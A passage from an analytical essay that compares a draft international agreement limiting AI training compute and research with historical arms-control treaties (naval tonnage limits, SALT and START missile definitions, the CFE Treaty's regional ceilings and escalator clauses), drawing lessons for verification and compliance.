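The draft agreement's limit of 10^24 FLOP is a hundred times lower than 10^26 and would still have stopped many of these runs, unless they used far less compute than Anthropic's upper figure indicates. But Kaplan also calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it. Much of that compute is used outside the final training run, so a cap on each run would not restrict it.

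### Computation after training

Inference is the other large category that a cap on training does not limit. A finished model can often solve harder problems if it writes out a longer chain of reasoning, or if its user runs it many times and keeps the best answer. OpenAI's o1 had about the same pretraining loss as GPT-4o but scored 15.5 points higher, partly because reinforcement learning had taught it to use longer reasoning.

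Models differ in how much they gain from running for longer. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR, in a research note of 5 December 2026, hypothesized that this difference might explain why OpenAI's loss has broken from its earlier trend while general capability scores have not. If the hypothesis is correct, neither the FLOP in a training run nor the loss at the end of pretraining would show how capable a model could become when its owner lets it run for longer.

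A model performs roughly two operations per active parameter for each token it produces. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters at a time, so each token takes about 7.4 × 10^10 FLOP. Using 10^24 FLOP for inference, as much as one training run at the draft's ceiling, would produce about 13.5 trillion tokens, almost as much text as its developers used in pretraining. Developers can train new models on the best of that output, so uncounted inference would improve the models that the ceiling covers.

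The draft's limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training would restrict some of that training, but not the reasoning itself. A cap on chips would restrict both, along with ordinary commercial use. The owner of a large data centre built to meet customer demand could switch its chips from answering customers to long reasoning on research problems.

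## Limiting improvement directly

Some treaties limited the quality of weapons as well as their number. Negotiators capped the size and gun calibre of ships, and restricted changes to the dimensions and weight of missiles. The 2025 draft agreement would do something similar for AI by listing permitted training techniques and banning some research.

### Battleships

The Washington treaty limited every new battleship to 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns. New aircraft carriers could generally displace up to 27,000 tons and carry no more than ten 8-inch guns. According to Naval Gazing, the gun limit was meant to stop a navy from building a battleship with a flight deck and calling it a carrier.

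Within a fixed weight, a ship with thicker armour had to give up speed or firepower, so these limits restrained quality without any formula for fighting strength like the yardstick of 1929. Outsiders could also roughly check the weight. Naval Gazing estimates that a navy could hide an excess of perhaps 30 per cent, or 10,500 tons on a 35,000-ton battleship, by reporting a false draught (the depth of the hull in the water), but that anything larger would look increasingly suspicious.

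The strictest control on quality was a halt in building. The powers agreed not to start any battleships for ten years, except for two allowed to Britain and a few allowed to France and Italy, which neither country began in the 1920s. After that, a navy could replace a ship only when it was 20 years old. The London treaty of 1930 extended the halt by five years. The halt kept navies from building their new designs, and a secret battleship would have been hard to hide because it would have had to sit for years in a large shipyard. The halt also badly damaged Britain's private battleship builders. Admiral David Beatty, one of the British delegates, had argued for slow, continuous building instead.

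The treaty still let navies add up to 3,000 tons to each existing ship for protection against aircraft and submarines. They could use the weight for deck armour or for bulges, hollow compartments along the hull that make a torpedo explode further from the ship's vital parts. They could not change the side armour or the calibre, number or mounting of the main guns.

Some of the improvements went beyond that purpose. The delegates seem not to have realised that deck armour, which stops bombs, also stops shells that fall steeply at long range. The United States was converting the carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* from battlecruiser hulls and could not make them effective within their limit of 33,000 tons, so it applied the allowance to them. It listed them at 33,000 tons with a note, though they displaced 36,000.

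The United States and Britain also disagreed over whether the treaty allowed guns to be modified to point higher. A gun that can point higher can shoot further, and better aiming equipment was making long-range fire practical. The treaty limited the width of a gun's barrel but not its range. The United States at first thought that the ban on changing gun mountings prohibited greater elevation, but later adopted Britain's view that it did not.

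### Silos and new types of missile

SALT I did little to control the quality of weapons. The text in the National Academies' *SALT I Interim Agreement* allows modernisation, subject to its other terms. The main physical restraint was the limit of 10 to 15 per cent on enlarging silos. The excavation was visible to satellites, and a silo's size limits the size of the missile it can hold. But the limit was loose enough to allow the SS-19.

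SALT II restricted the missiles themselves. The Carter administration first proposed a ban on all new types of land-based intercontinental missile, according to The Washington Post's *Two Sticking Points of SALT* (1986). The Soviet Union refused, and the two sides settled on one new type each. This suited both, since the United States was planning the MX and the Soviet Union was developing its own new missile. Ralph Earle, who led the American delegation at the end of the talks, later called the rule "a gesture" towards the limits on quality that Washington had wanted.

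For this rule, the text at the American Presidency Project defined a missile as new if it differed in any listed feature from every type flight-tested by 1 May 1979. The State Department's *Definitions Annex* for START I has a similar list with different thresholds.

| Feature | New type under SALT II | New type under START I |
|---|---|---|
| Number of stages | Any change | Any change |
| Liquid or solid fuel | Any change | Any change |
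| Length | Change of more than 5% | Change of at least 10%, in the first stage or in the missile without its front section |
| Diameter | Change of more than 5% | Change of at least 5% in the first stage |
| Launch-weight | Change of more than 5% | Change of at least 10% |
| Throw-weight | Change of more than 5% | Increase of at least 21%, with a change of at least 5% in first-stage length |

SALT II also prevented the one permitted new missile from being modified into another. After its 25th test launch, or the last launch before deployment if that came sooner, its length, diameter, launch-weight and throw-weight could not change by more than 5 per cent.

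START I made it harder for a missile to count as a new type because the parties' incentives had reversed. SALT II forbade a second new type, so a party wanted a changed missile to count as old. START I did not limit the number of new types, but it attributed a specific number of warheads to each type, so a party might want a slightly altered missile to count as new and escape the old type's number. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Terms and Their Definitions* explains that the higher thresholds would require a party to put significant engineering and flight-testing into a missile before it could count as new. A missile 8 per cent longer than its predecessor, with 15 per cent more throw-weight and no other changes, was new under SALT II but old under START I.

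Throw-weight was among the last points the START negotiators settled. According to the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs*, the Soviets resisted including it in the definition, although the Americans considered it the best measure of what a missile could do.

### The SS-25

The Soviet Union first tested the ten-warhead SS-24 in October 1982 and declared it as its one new type. In February 1983 it began testing the SS-25, a smaller, single-warhead missile that a truck could carry. The Soviet government said this was a modernised SS-13, a single-warhead missile from the 1960s, but the American government said it was a second new type. Reagan formally charged a violation in February 1985 in *Message to the Congress Transmitting a Report on Soviet Noncompliance*.

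Both missiles burned solid fuel, and the argument was mainly about throw-weight. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency said the SS-25's throw-weight was 50 per cent greater than the SS-13's, ten times the permitted difference. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, chief of the Soviet General Staff, replied in June 1986 that the Americans had underestimated the old missile and overestimated the new one.

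The American errors would have had to be large for that to make the SS-25 legal. If both estimates were off by the same factor, the one for the SS-13 would have been about 16 per cent too low and the one for the SS-25 about 20 per cent too high. Miller (1985) pointed out in *SALT Shakers* that errors of that size were possible for the SS-13, because the Soviet Union had deployed few of them and American intelligence had less reliable data on it than on later missiles. He described the case as a dispute about facts, since the treaty was clear but the evidence was uncertain. Time's *Questions About Soviet Cheating* reported that some analysts instead blamed the treaty's definition, which they thought might contain a loophole that allowed the missile.

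The two sides had a joint commission for settling such questions but did not use it this time. In the 1970s, when the Americans suspected the Soviet Union of building extra missile silos, the Soviets gave them information there showing that the structures held no missiles. Moscow refused to discuss the SS-25 in the commission because, it said, the United States had never ratified SALT II.

In the data exchanged with START I in 1991, the Soviet Union listed a throw-weight of 600 kilograms for the SS-13 and 1,000 for the SS-25. START I measured throw-weight somewhat differently from SALT II, but the SS-25's figure is two-thirds higher, so the American charge was probably correct. By 1991 the SS-25 had been in service for years. Reagan cited the missile in late May 1986 among his reasons for abandoning the SALT II limits, and The Washington Post reported the next month that 72 were deployed.

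### Encrypted test data

The Americans had to estimate throw-weight by tracking Soviet test flights and intercepting telemetry, the measurements that a missile radios to the ground as it flies. Analysts could work out the payload's weight from the missile's acceleration and fuel use. A test missile typically sent telemetry on 40 to 60 channels. The Soviet Union had encoded some of these channels since the mid-1970s, and it encoded more on the SS-25 than on any other missile, according to American officials.

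SALT II allowed the encoding of telemetry unless it impeded verification of the treaty. American negotiators conceded that deciding when it did so was a "judgment call". They could not easily write a more precise rule, because listing the channels they needed would have revealed to the Soviets what American listening posts could pick up. For several years they were forbidden even to mention telemetry in the talks. The same secrecy weakened their later complaints, because the Soviets asked for specific charges and a full answer would have revealed American capabilities.

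Soviet encoding increased sharply around 1981. Earle thought this was a response to the American decision not to ratify the treaty. If he was right, the case shows that a quality limit can depend on the rest of an agreement. The Soviet Union kept its launchers, which satellites could count, within the agreed numbers, while sharing less of the information needed to judge the missiles inside them.

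START I replaced the vague clause with a ban, with limited exceptions, on encoding telemetry or recording it on board for later recovery instead of broadcasting it. Each side also had to give the other almost all the data from its missile flights and any equipment needed to play it back. If one side declared a missile new because of its launch weight, the other could have the old and new missiles weighed.

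### The limit on nuclear tests

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 barred the United States and the Soviet Union from underground nuclear weapon tests above 150 kilotons, but it let both countries keep larger warheads and design new ones. Around 1990, the United States put a warhead of about 475 kilotons on its Trident II missile after testing the design at lower yields.

Other countries could detect every large test by its shock waves, but their size depends on the surrounding rock as well as the explosion. In his 1985 message, Reagan therefore said only that the Soviet Union was "likely" to have broken the limit, whereas he stated the SS-25 violation as a fact.

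The draft agreement's limit on each training run would be harder to get around. A bomb designer can test part of a weapon and build the rest from calculation, but an AI developer has to carry out a large run to get a large model, even if small runs can predict how it would perform.

### What outsiders could measure

The parts of these controls that succeeded limited a few physical quantities, such as a ship's tonnage or a silo's width. Improvements that did not change those quantities, such as greater missile accuracy, were mostly left unrestricted.

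Testing and development also gave other governments time to react, and battleships gave them even more warning than missiles did. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Missile Violates Pact* reported that American officials had known about the SS-25 for more than two years before Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger confirmed its deployment in October 1985.

Negotiators became more cautious about restricting work they could not observe. The parties had promised in SALT II not to "develop, test, or deploy" certain weapons, but in START I they promised not to "produce, flight-test, or deploy" them. According to the Federation of American Scientists, "develop" was dropped because it is easier to verify that a party has not produced something than that it has not developed it, and because the two governments had disagreed about what the word meant in the 1972 treaty on missile defences.

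### Permitted techniques and restricted research

The draft agreement, by contrast, restricts development itself. Scher and colleagues say they dislike restricting research but see no alternative, because their limits on hardware would otherwise lose their value. If the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, as they assume, the largest safe unmonitored cluster shrinks at the same rate. A limit of 16 H100s would fall to 5.3 after one year, 1.8 after two and 0.6 after three. At the sixfold rate that Ho and colleagues found, the limit would fall below a single chip within two years, and inspectors would then have to monitor ordinary computers.

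One of the draft's two main controls is a whitelist of the techniques allowed in training runs above 10^22 FLOP. The developer must submit all its code and data before a run, and the inspectors who approve the run check the code against the list. The draft's definition of training methods covers network design, the training algorithm, data selection and generation, and how a developer divides work among chips.

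The other control applies to research at any scale. The draft restricts work on:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train
- training spread across many sites, or designed to evade the thresholds
- better AI chips and better ways of making them

A technical body would sort this research into controlled and prohibited categories. Governments would monitor controlled research, and parties could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal if it did not advance general abilities.

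A whitelist avoids some of the trouble that SALT II had with the word "new", because anything not on the list is forbidden. But inspectors would still have to decide whether a modified technique still counted as the approved one. SALT II listed six features of a missile to compare, but an algorithm has no length or launch-weight. Nearly every training run uses a slightly different mixture of data, and the draft has no equivalent of the 5 per cent rule to separate a routine change from an innovation.

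### A flight test for algorithms

The monitored training run is the nearest equivalent to a flight test. Inspectors who find an unapproved method in the code have evidence of forbidden research, much as a radar track was evidence of a new missile. But a developer could test a method without approval in a run below 10^22 FLOP, whereas a missile has to fly in the open. An unmonitored cluster of sixteen H100s could complete 50 runs of about that size in a year.

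Barnett estimates that about half of the pretraining innovations in two leading models would have fitted through that gap. The whitelist would work better against methods whose benefits appear only in large runs. It would also stop a developer from openly using a forbidden method in any run large enough to need approval, even if the original research went undetected.

The draft also provides for evaluations of models trained in the monitored range, partly to detect progress that happens despite the ban. If a model trained with 10^23 FLOP performed like an earlier one that took 6 × 10^23, inspectors would have reason to check whether the developer had found a better training method. Inspectors can similarly estimate a missile's throw-weight from a test flight without a full account of how the missile works.

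The parties could turn this into a rule by training a small reference model twice on the same data, once with the approved code and once with the disputed code. If the disputed code reduced the computation needed to reach the same loss by more than an agreed percentage, it would count as a new technique. At 10^21 FLOP, each run would take sixteen H100s about 18 hours. The test would miss methods that help only at larger scales and those that improve reinforcement learning instead of pretraining. It would also need the developer's real code, so it could not expose a secret project.

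To find secret projects, the draft relies mainly on information from people. Governments would interview researchers, follow their employment and place auditors in high-risk organisations, and they could offer whistleblowers asylum. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. That is few enough to keep track of. However, they admit that a different approach to AI might need only a few people and ordinary hardware.

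AI systems could also do some of the forbidden research themselves. In 2025 Scher and colleagues thought that existing systems did not seem obviously capable of advancing it substantially. The reported doubling of Anthropic's pace of development by November 2026 makes that assumption less safe, although the cause of the doubling is disputed. A data centre running an approved model on research problems would need few human researchers, and inspectors would have to distinguish its work from ordinary customer use. According to the draft, this is much harder to verify than whether someone is training a new model.

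Algorithms also don't take as long to develop as missiles. A developer who has tested a method on a small model can copy the code to a large cluster in minutes. Inspectors could delay legal use of the method by requiring approval before each run, but a government that broke the agreement would give much less warning than two years of missile test flights did.

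## Regional ceilings within the total: the CFE Treaty and its revision

Limits on the number and quality of weapons do not restrict where a party keeps them. Location hardly matters for long-range missiles, which can reach their targets from almost anywhere in their owner's territory. It matters for tanks, because they have to travel to the battle and an army can attack successfully if it outnumbers the defender in one place. Suppose two alliances have 20,000 tanks each. If the defender spreads its tanks evenly over four sectors and the attacker gathers 15,000 in one of them, the attacker outnumbers the defender there by three to one. The CFE negotiators wanted to rule out a surprise attack, so they added regional ceilings to the equal totals for the two alliances.

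### Nested zones and flanks

The *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* sets these limits on each alliance's weapons in active units:

| Area | Tanks | Armoured combat vehicles | Artillery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre: Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands, Luxembourg, Poland, Czechoslovakia, Hungary | 7,500 | 11,250 | 5,000 |
| Centre plus Britain, France, Italy, Denmark and four western Soviet military districts | 10,300 | 19,260 | 9,100 |
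| All of the above plus Spain, Portugal and the Moscow and Volga-Ural districts | 11,800 | 21,400 | 11,000 |
| Flanks: Norway, Iceland, Greece, Turkey, Bulgaria, Romania and the Leningrad, Odessa, Transcaucasus and North Caucasus districts | 4,700 | 5,900 | 6,000 |
| Whole treaty area | 16,500 | 27,300 | 17,000 |

The three central areas are nested, and each ceiling includes the weapons in the smaller areas. A tank in East Germany counted against all three. Moving it back to Moscow freed room under the two inner ceilings, but the Soviet army could bring it forward again only if both still had room. This made it easier to move weapons away from the line between the alliances than towards it.

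The CFE Treaty sets a separate ceiling for the flanks. Slocombe, a US Defense Department official, told the Senate in April 1997 that Norway and Turkey had feared Soviet forces leaving Central Europe would settle near their borders. This ceiling prevented the Soviet Union from filling the flanks with units it had withdrawn from the centre.

Each alliance could own another 3,500 tanks if it kept them in fenced storage sites. Except when removing small numbers for maintenance, a government had to give 42 days' notice before taking tanks out, and an alliance could have no more than 550 out at once. Other governments would have had several weeks' warning before any stored tanks could lawfully be brought into use.

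A further rule, often called the sufficiency rule, limited each state to about a third of all the weapons covered by the treaty in the area. For tanks, the maximum was 13,300 of the 40,000 allowed to the two alliances together. Only the Soviet Union came near it, and its quota of 13,150 left 6,850 for the other five Warsaw Pact members.

### Dividing the Soviet quota

The Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, before the treaty entered into force. In May 1992 eight successor states met in Tashkent and divided the Soviet quota. The treaty had allowed the Soviet Union 1,800 armoured combat vehicles in active units on the flanks. Russia received 580 of these and Ukraine 350, which left 870 for Moldova, Georgia, Armenia and Azerbaijan. Russia could also keep 800 in storage, but only in part of the northern flank.

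Wallner (1997) points out in *The Implementation of Conventional Arms Control Agreements* that Russia's flank covered more than half of its European territory. The treaty let Russia station 15 times as many armoured vehicles in the small Kaliningrad region on the Baltic as in the flank. The zones had made sense when the likely battlefield was Germany, but Russia's generals now expected trouble in the Caucasus, where they wanted armoured vehicles more than tanks. In the autumn of 1992, Russia and Ukraine began asking for relief from the flank limits. Ukraine objected mainly to the cost of moving units inland and building new bases for them.

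In December 1994 Russia went to war against separatists in Chechnya, in the North Caucasus. It sent more than 40,000 soldiers and police there within a month, and by spring its equipment far exceeded the flank limits, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The limits were due to take full effect in November 1995. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Allies Alter Treaty to Save It, Letting Russia Keep More Tanks*, President Clinton told President Yeltsin in May that Russia had to meet that deadline, but NATO reconsidered once it became clear that Russia would not reduce its forces near Chechnya.

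Russia broke the treaty on the first day the limits applied. According to Wallner, it had also improved its reported flank figures by almost 50 per cent, partly by leaving out marines and a paratroop regiment. The 30 parties agreed to treat the breach as a technical violation while they negotiated.

### The 1996 flank agreement

Russia had asked for an "exclusion zone" in the south where the limits would not apply. NATO refused, because Russia could have used such a zone to build up forces near Turkey and the other former Soviet republics, and offered to redraw the boundaries of the flank zone instead. The agreement of 31 May 1996, reproduced in Overheid.nl's *Final Document of the First Conference* (1996), removed Russia's Pskov, Volgograd and Astrakhan regions, part of Rostov, a repair base at Kushchevskaya and Ukraine's Odessa region from the flank zone.

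President Clinton's submission to Congress, the U.S. Senate's *Flank Document Agreement to the CFE Treaty* (1997), explained that the agreement did not change the flank limits but applied them to a smaller area. That was correct, but Russia could now keep many more weapons on the same land:

| Russian ceiling, including storage | Tanks | Armoured combat vehicles | Artillery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original flank area, 1992 | 1,300 | 1,380 | 1,680 |
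| Original flank area, 1996 agreement | 1,800 | 3,700 | 2,400 |
| Smaller flank area, 1996 agreement | 1,300 | 1,380 | 1,680 |
| Smaller flank area, 1999 treaty | 1,300 | 2,140 | 1,680 |

The ceiling on armoured vehicles in the original area rose by a factor of 2.7 but was still below the 4,397 that Russia had there in January 1996, so Russia had to remove about 700 by the end of May 1999. The agreement also set limits of between 310 and 600 armoured vehicles in each of four regions it took out of the zone, so that Russia could not gather them all in one place. In return for the looser limits, Russia accepted up to ten more inspections a year and had to report its holdings in the original area every six months instead of every year.

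Slocombe's main argument for the bargain was that Russian officers had threatened to urge withdrawal from the whole treaty. Russia had met its other obligations well, and losing that compliance would have harmed NATO more than extra vehicles in Volgograd. The objection is that the bargain rewarded a violation, and the larger allowance did not end the problem. In October 1999, during a second war in Chechnya, a State Department spokesman said that Russia was "many, many hundreds" of armoured vehicles over the limit and had been for a long time, according to the Acronym Institute's *US Alleges Russian CFE Treaty Violations in Chechnya* (1999).

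### National and territorial ceilings

The 1990 text defined each group by the treaties its members had signed, so Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic still belonged to the same group as Russia after they joined NATO in March 1999. They had to coordinate their limits with Russia, according to the White House's *Adaptation of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE)* (1999).

In Istanbul on 19 November 1999, the 30 parties signed a revision that dropped the groups, the nested zones and the sufficiency rule. The text is in Tractatenblad's *Agreement on Adaptation of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (2001). It gave each state two kinds of ceiling:

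- A national ceiling limited the weapons a state owned anywhere in the treaty area.
- A territorial ceiling limited the tanks, armoured vehicles and artillery on a state's soil, whoever owned them.

Germany, for example, could own 3,444 tanks and have 4,704 on its territory, which left room for 1,260 belonging to its allies. Poland's national and territorial ceilings were both 1,730 tanks, so it could permanently host foreign tanks only if it kept fewer of its own. The United States had a national ceiling of 1,812 tanks but no territorial one, since it has no land in Europe. The national tank ceilings added up to 35,574, which was 11 per cent less than the limit of 40,000 set in 1990.

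A state could raise a ceiling only if another state lowered its own by the same amount. Unless every party consented, it could add no more than 150 tanks in five years. In a crisis, most states outside the flanks could temporarily host up to 459 tanks above their territorial ceiling, while flank states could host up to 153. If a temporary deployment exceeded 153 tanks, the parties had to meet within seven days so that the states involved could explain it.

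The revision kept a flank limit inside Russia but allowed 760 more armoured vehicles than before. It also required the host country's explicit consent to foreign forces, unless a UN Security Council resolution or international law otherwise allowed them. Georgia and Moldova wanted this rule because Russian troops were on their territory.

### Russian troops in Georgia and Moldova

Russia made promises about those troops at the same conference. Under the OSCE's *Final Act of the Conference of the States Parties* (1999), Russia would cut its forces in Georgia to 153 tanks, 241 armoured vehicles and 140 artillery pieces by the end of 2000, close its bases at Vaziani and Gudauta by July 2001, and negotiate with Georgia about two other bases. It would also remove or destroy its treaty-limited equipment in Moldova by the end of 2001.

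The revision needed ratification by all 30 parties. Clinton said he would not send it to the Senate until Russia complied with the new limits, and NATO took the same position in December 1999, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Pledges CFE Compliance* (2000). A Russian general later announced that Russia had complied, according to Interfax's *Russia fulfils obligations under adapted CFE treaty*. The general said that both Georgian bases had closed, that the equipment limited by the treaty had left Moldova or been scrapped, and that on 1 January 2002 Russia had 1,300 tanks, 2,140 armoured vehicles and 1,680 artillery pieces on the flank. These figures equal the ceilings exactly, so the general seems to have been declaring compliance rather than reporting a count.

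Russian forces nevertheless stayed in Georgia and Moldova, so the United States and its allies refused to ratify the revised treaty. Russia replied that its promises about the two countries were separate from the treaty. Rosa Hernández (2023), in *Russia Formally Withdraws From CFE Treaty*, reports that only Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia and Ukraine ratified it, and that Ukraine did not deposit its ratification documents.

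Each side had a reasonable case. Russia was right that the promises were political commitments in a separate document, but the new treaty's consent rule would have meant little if the treaty had entered into force while unwanted troops remained. Making ratification conditional gave the West some leverage over Russia, but when that leverage failed, the parties were left with the 1990 treaty.

### Suspension and withdrawal

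On 13 July 2007, President Putin signed a decree suspending the treaty, effective 150 days after Russia notified the other parties. The Foreign Ministry called the treaty "hopelessly outdated" in an explanation that Loshchinin (2007) sent to the Conference on Disarmament in *Letter dated 18 July 2007 from the Permanent Representative*. The ministry complained that limits inside Russia hampered its fight against terrorism, that some new NATO members had never joined the treaty, and that enlargement had put NATO over the old alliance limits, especially on the flanks.

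The 1999 ceilings lend some support to the last complaint. They allowed Greece, Turkey and Norway 4,700 tanks between them, exactly NATO's old flank limit. Bulgaria and Romania, which joined NATO in 2004, brought the total to 7,550. But the actual forces were smaller than these ceilings. The old treaty also still counted Bulgaria and Romania in the eastern group, so NATO had not broken its terms.

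After suspending the CFE Treaty, Russia stopped supplying data and accepting inspections, and considered itself free of every limit. The American government said the suspension had no valid legal basis. In 2011 the United States stopped carrying out some of its obligations towards Russia but kept to the treaty with the other parties, and in 2015 Russia left the treaty's consultative group. When Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, it had gone 14 years without observing any CFE limit on where it could gather its forces.

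Russia completed its formal withdrawal at midnight on 7 November 2023, according to TASS (2023). AP's *NATO freezes Cold War-era treaty after Russia withdraws* (2023) reported that NATO's members suspended the treaty hours later. NATO said its members could not go on observing the treaty while Russia did not. According to Sullivan's *Statement from National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on United States Suspension* (2023), the American suspension took effect on 7 December, on the legal ground that circumstances had fundamentally changed.

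### The weapons destroyed

The treaty worked much better at removing weapons than at controlling where they were. Each state had to complete 25 per cent of its cuts within 16 months, 60 per cent within 28 and all of them within 40. By the deadline in November 1995, the parties had removed 47,424 weapons, 95 per cent of the number required, according to Wallner. These included 18,295 tanks and 17,435 armoured vehicles. The total later passed 72,000, according to Rosa Hernández. Inspectors made 2,351 visits in the first 40 months and found few serious problems outside the Caucasus.

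Germany, which had inherited the East German army's equipment, met a substantial part of its obligation by selling or giving weapons to NATO allies instead of destroying them. Other states exported weapons to avoid the cost of destruction. Belarus stopped cutting up tanks for eight months in 1995 because it could not afford the work. Russia had separately pledged to destroy 14,500 weapons beyond the Urals by the end of 1995, but had carried out only about a third of that pledge by the deadline. The other parties gave it until 2000 and agreed that, under certain conditions, it could leave vehicles outdoors with their engine covers open until they rusted beyond use.

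The encyclopedia entry *CFE Treaty* points out that the cuts barely affected NATO. The Soviet successor states could not have paid for such large armies in any case, but without the treaty they could have stored the surplus, and their neighbours would have had no right to watch its destruction. By May 1996 the parties' holdings were well below the overall limits. Only the flank limits still constrained Russia, and they caused most of the trouble.

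### Regional limits on computing capacity

Location matters less for chips than for tanks. A data centre stays in one place, but its owner can send it work over a network from another continent and copy the finished model anywhere, so limiting chips in a zone around a border would not keep a threat away from neighbouring countries. The location of chips matters more for inspections, because inspectors need the host government's permission to enter and enough staff to cover every site.

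The paired ceilings of 1999 might be more useful than the zones. Companies own data centres abroad, and Chinese firms rent computing capacity outside China. A treaty could count each chip against both the country whose companies control it and the country where it is located, so moving it across a border would not free any allowance. It is usually clear whose army owns a tank, but rented capacity would be hard to assign because a customer can conceal its identity by using an intermediary.

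A ceiling on each site would slow a party that decided to break the agreement. At half their theoretical speed, 1,000 H100s would need about 23 days to perform 10^24 FLOP, ten times as long as 10,000 H100s would. But smaller sites would mean more places to inspect, which is why the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues gathers chips into monitored facilities. The delay would shrink if developers could train one model across several sites.

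## Raising or dropping a ceiling: the London naval treaties of 1930 and 1936

The CFE parties tried to revise their ceilings through a new agreement that all 30 of them had to ratify, and it never entered into force. The naval powers of the 1930s had a quicker method, an escalator clause that let a party exceed a ceiling when a state outside the treaty built beyond it, and gave the other parties matching rights.

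### Article 21 of the 1930 treaty

France and Italy signed the London treaty of 1930 but stayed out of Part III, the tonnage limits on cruisers, destroyers and submarines that bound the United States, the British Empire and Japan. Britain in particular needed some protection in case its European neighbours built more ships. Article 21 of the *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* provided it in four steps:

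1. A party decides that new construction by a state outside Part III has materially affected its security.
2. It tells the other two parties how much extra tonnage it needs in each category, and why.
3. It may then make the increase, without a waiting period or anyone's approval.
4. The other two may make a proportionate increase in the same categories, and all three consult.

Britain invoked the clause in July 1936, less than six months before the treaty expired, so that it could keep 40,000 tons of old destroyers above its limit of 150,000 tons. It had first hoped to settle the matter by friendly negotiation, but the Americans preferred a formal notice and reserved the right to a matching increase, according to US Secretary of State Cordell Hull in *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Bingham)*.

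Britain's request to keep 40,000 extra tons, an increase of 27 per cent, allowed the United States to keep another 40,000 and Japan about 28,000, for a total of about 108,000 across the three navies. The Americans took up their share "very reluctantly", according to Papers Past's *NAVAL TREATY*.

Japan did not have enough old destroyers to use its share, so it proposed to keep 11,059 tons of destroyers and 15,598 tons of submarines, as Papers Past reported. The United States objected that a matching increase had to be in the same category. It asked Japan to invoke the clause separately for submarines, which would entitle the other two navies to keep more submarines as well, according to the Poverty Bay Herald's *JAPANESE NAVY* (1936).

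Japan agreed in December, citing national defence "in the present international situation" and Britain's decision to invoke the clause over four of its cruisers. Japan did not mention any new construction by a power outside Part III, which Article 21 required. The State Department did not object. In a statement attached to *Memorandum by Messrs. William T. Turner and Eugene H. Dooman*, it accepted that Japan was the sole judge of its own security, provided it used Article 21. In practice, a party could trigger the clause just by stating that it needed more ships.

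These increases mattered little because the ceilings applied to each fleet as it stood on 31 December 1936, the day the treaty expired, and the extra tonnage consisted of old ships that the navies would otherwise have scrapped. *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Bingham) to the Secretary of State* reports that a British official told Bingham that Japan's old submarines were not very alarming.

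### Japan leaves the naval treaties

The Washington treaty was to run until at least 31 December 1936 and to end only after a party had given two years' notice. Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, just in time to end the treaty on the earliest possible date. In the accompanying note, *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, Saito explained that Japan wanted to end the 5:5:3 ratio system it had accepted. Japan had asked the other powers to join it in giving notice, but none agreed.

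The five powers met in London in December 1935, and Japan proposed a common upper limit for every navy. The objection, according to an American account reproduced by ibiblio, was that the powers had different needs and vulnerabilities, so equal fleets would have made Japan superior. The American delegate rejected the proposal on 15 January 1936, and the Japanese walked out. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, American and British leaders were not alarmed, because they were convinced they could win any building race.

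### What the 1936 treaty kept

On 25 March 1936, the United States, Britain and France signed a new treaty that did not limit total tonnage but kept limits on individual ships. The treaty's text (NavWeaps, *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*) capped battleships at 35,000 tons, aircraft carriers at 23,000 (down from 27,000) and submarines at 2,000. The parties also agreed not to build any battleships between 10,000 and 17,500 tons before 1943. This left a wide gap between the largest cruiser and the smallest permitted battleship, so a navy could not gradually enlarge its cruisers until they outclassed everyone else's.

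The 1936 treaty's main innovation was the exchange of building plans. By the end of April each year, every party had to tell the others how many ships of each type it intended to build. It also had to send details of each ship, including its displacement, dimensions, speed and guns, at least four months before laying the keel. Any important change to the design restarted the four-month wait. A country could then surprise the others with a ship already under construction only by lying or staying outside the treaty.

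Since Japan was outside, the drafters included several ways to loosen the limits:

| Article | Trigger | Delay | What parties could then do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A Washington power had not accepted 14-inch guns by 1 April 1937 at the latest | None | Mount 16-inch guns |
| 6 | Any state's cruiser building threatened a party's security | Normal notice of new ships | Build cruisers of up to 10,000 tons, with 8-inch guns |
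| 24 | A party was at war | None | Suspend any obligation |
| 25 | An outside state authorised, built or acquired a battleship, carrier or submarine beyond the limits | Three months | Exceed the limits on size and guns |
| 26 | Any other change of circumstances affected a party's security | Three months | Change the year's building programme |

Article 25 was stricter than Article 21 of the 1930 treaty. A party could invoke it only if a foreign ship broke the limits, whereas it could have invoked Article 21 based on its own opinion of foreign building. The party also had to state exactly how far it wanted to depart from the limits, then spend three months consulting the others on how to keep the departures small. If they had not agreed on new limits by then, every party was free to depart from the old ones, including those that had not asked for a change.

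### From 14-inch to 16-inch guns

The gun limit was the first to change. By early 1937 the United States, Britain, France, Italy, Germany and the Soviet Union had accepted a 14-inch limit, with an exception for two Soviet ships, according to the U.S. State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Grew)*. Japan, the only other important naval power, had not accepted it by the 1 April deadline, so the limit rose to 16 inches.

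The United States tried to preserve the 14-inch limit. It had begun work on two battleships and had to choose their guns, so it asked the other four Washington powers whether they would still keep to the limit. In the message, published by the U.S. State Department as *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Bingham)*, the government warned that the president might otherwise have to choose 16-inch guns. Japan refused, and the Americans fitted the larger guns.

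Britain could not respond as easily. Heavy guns took longer to make than any other part of a battleship, and Britain had already ordered 14-inch guns for its five new ships, so it kept them. Because Britain had acted on the lower limit before the deadline, it ended up with smaller guns than the countries that waited.

### From 35,000 to 45,000 tons

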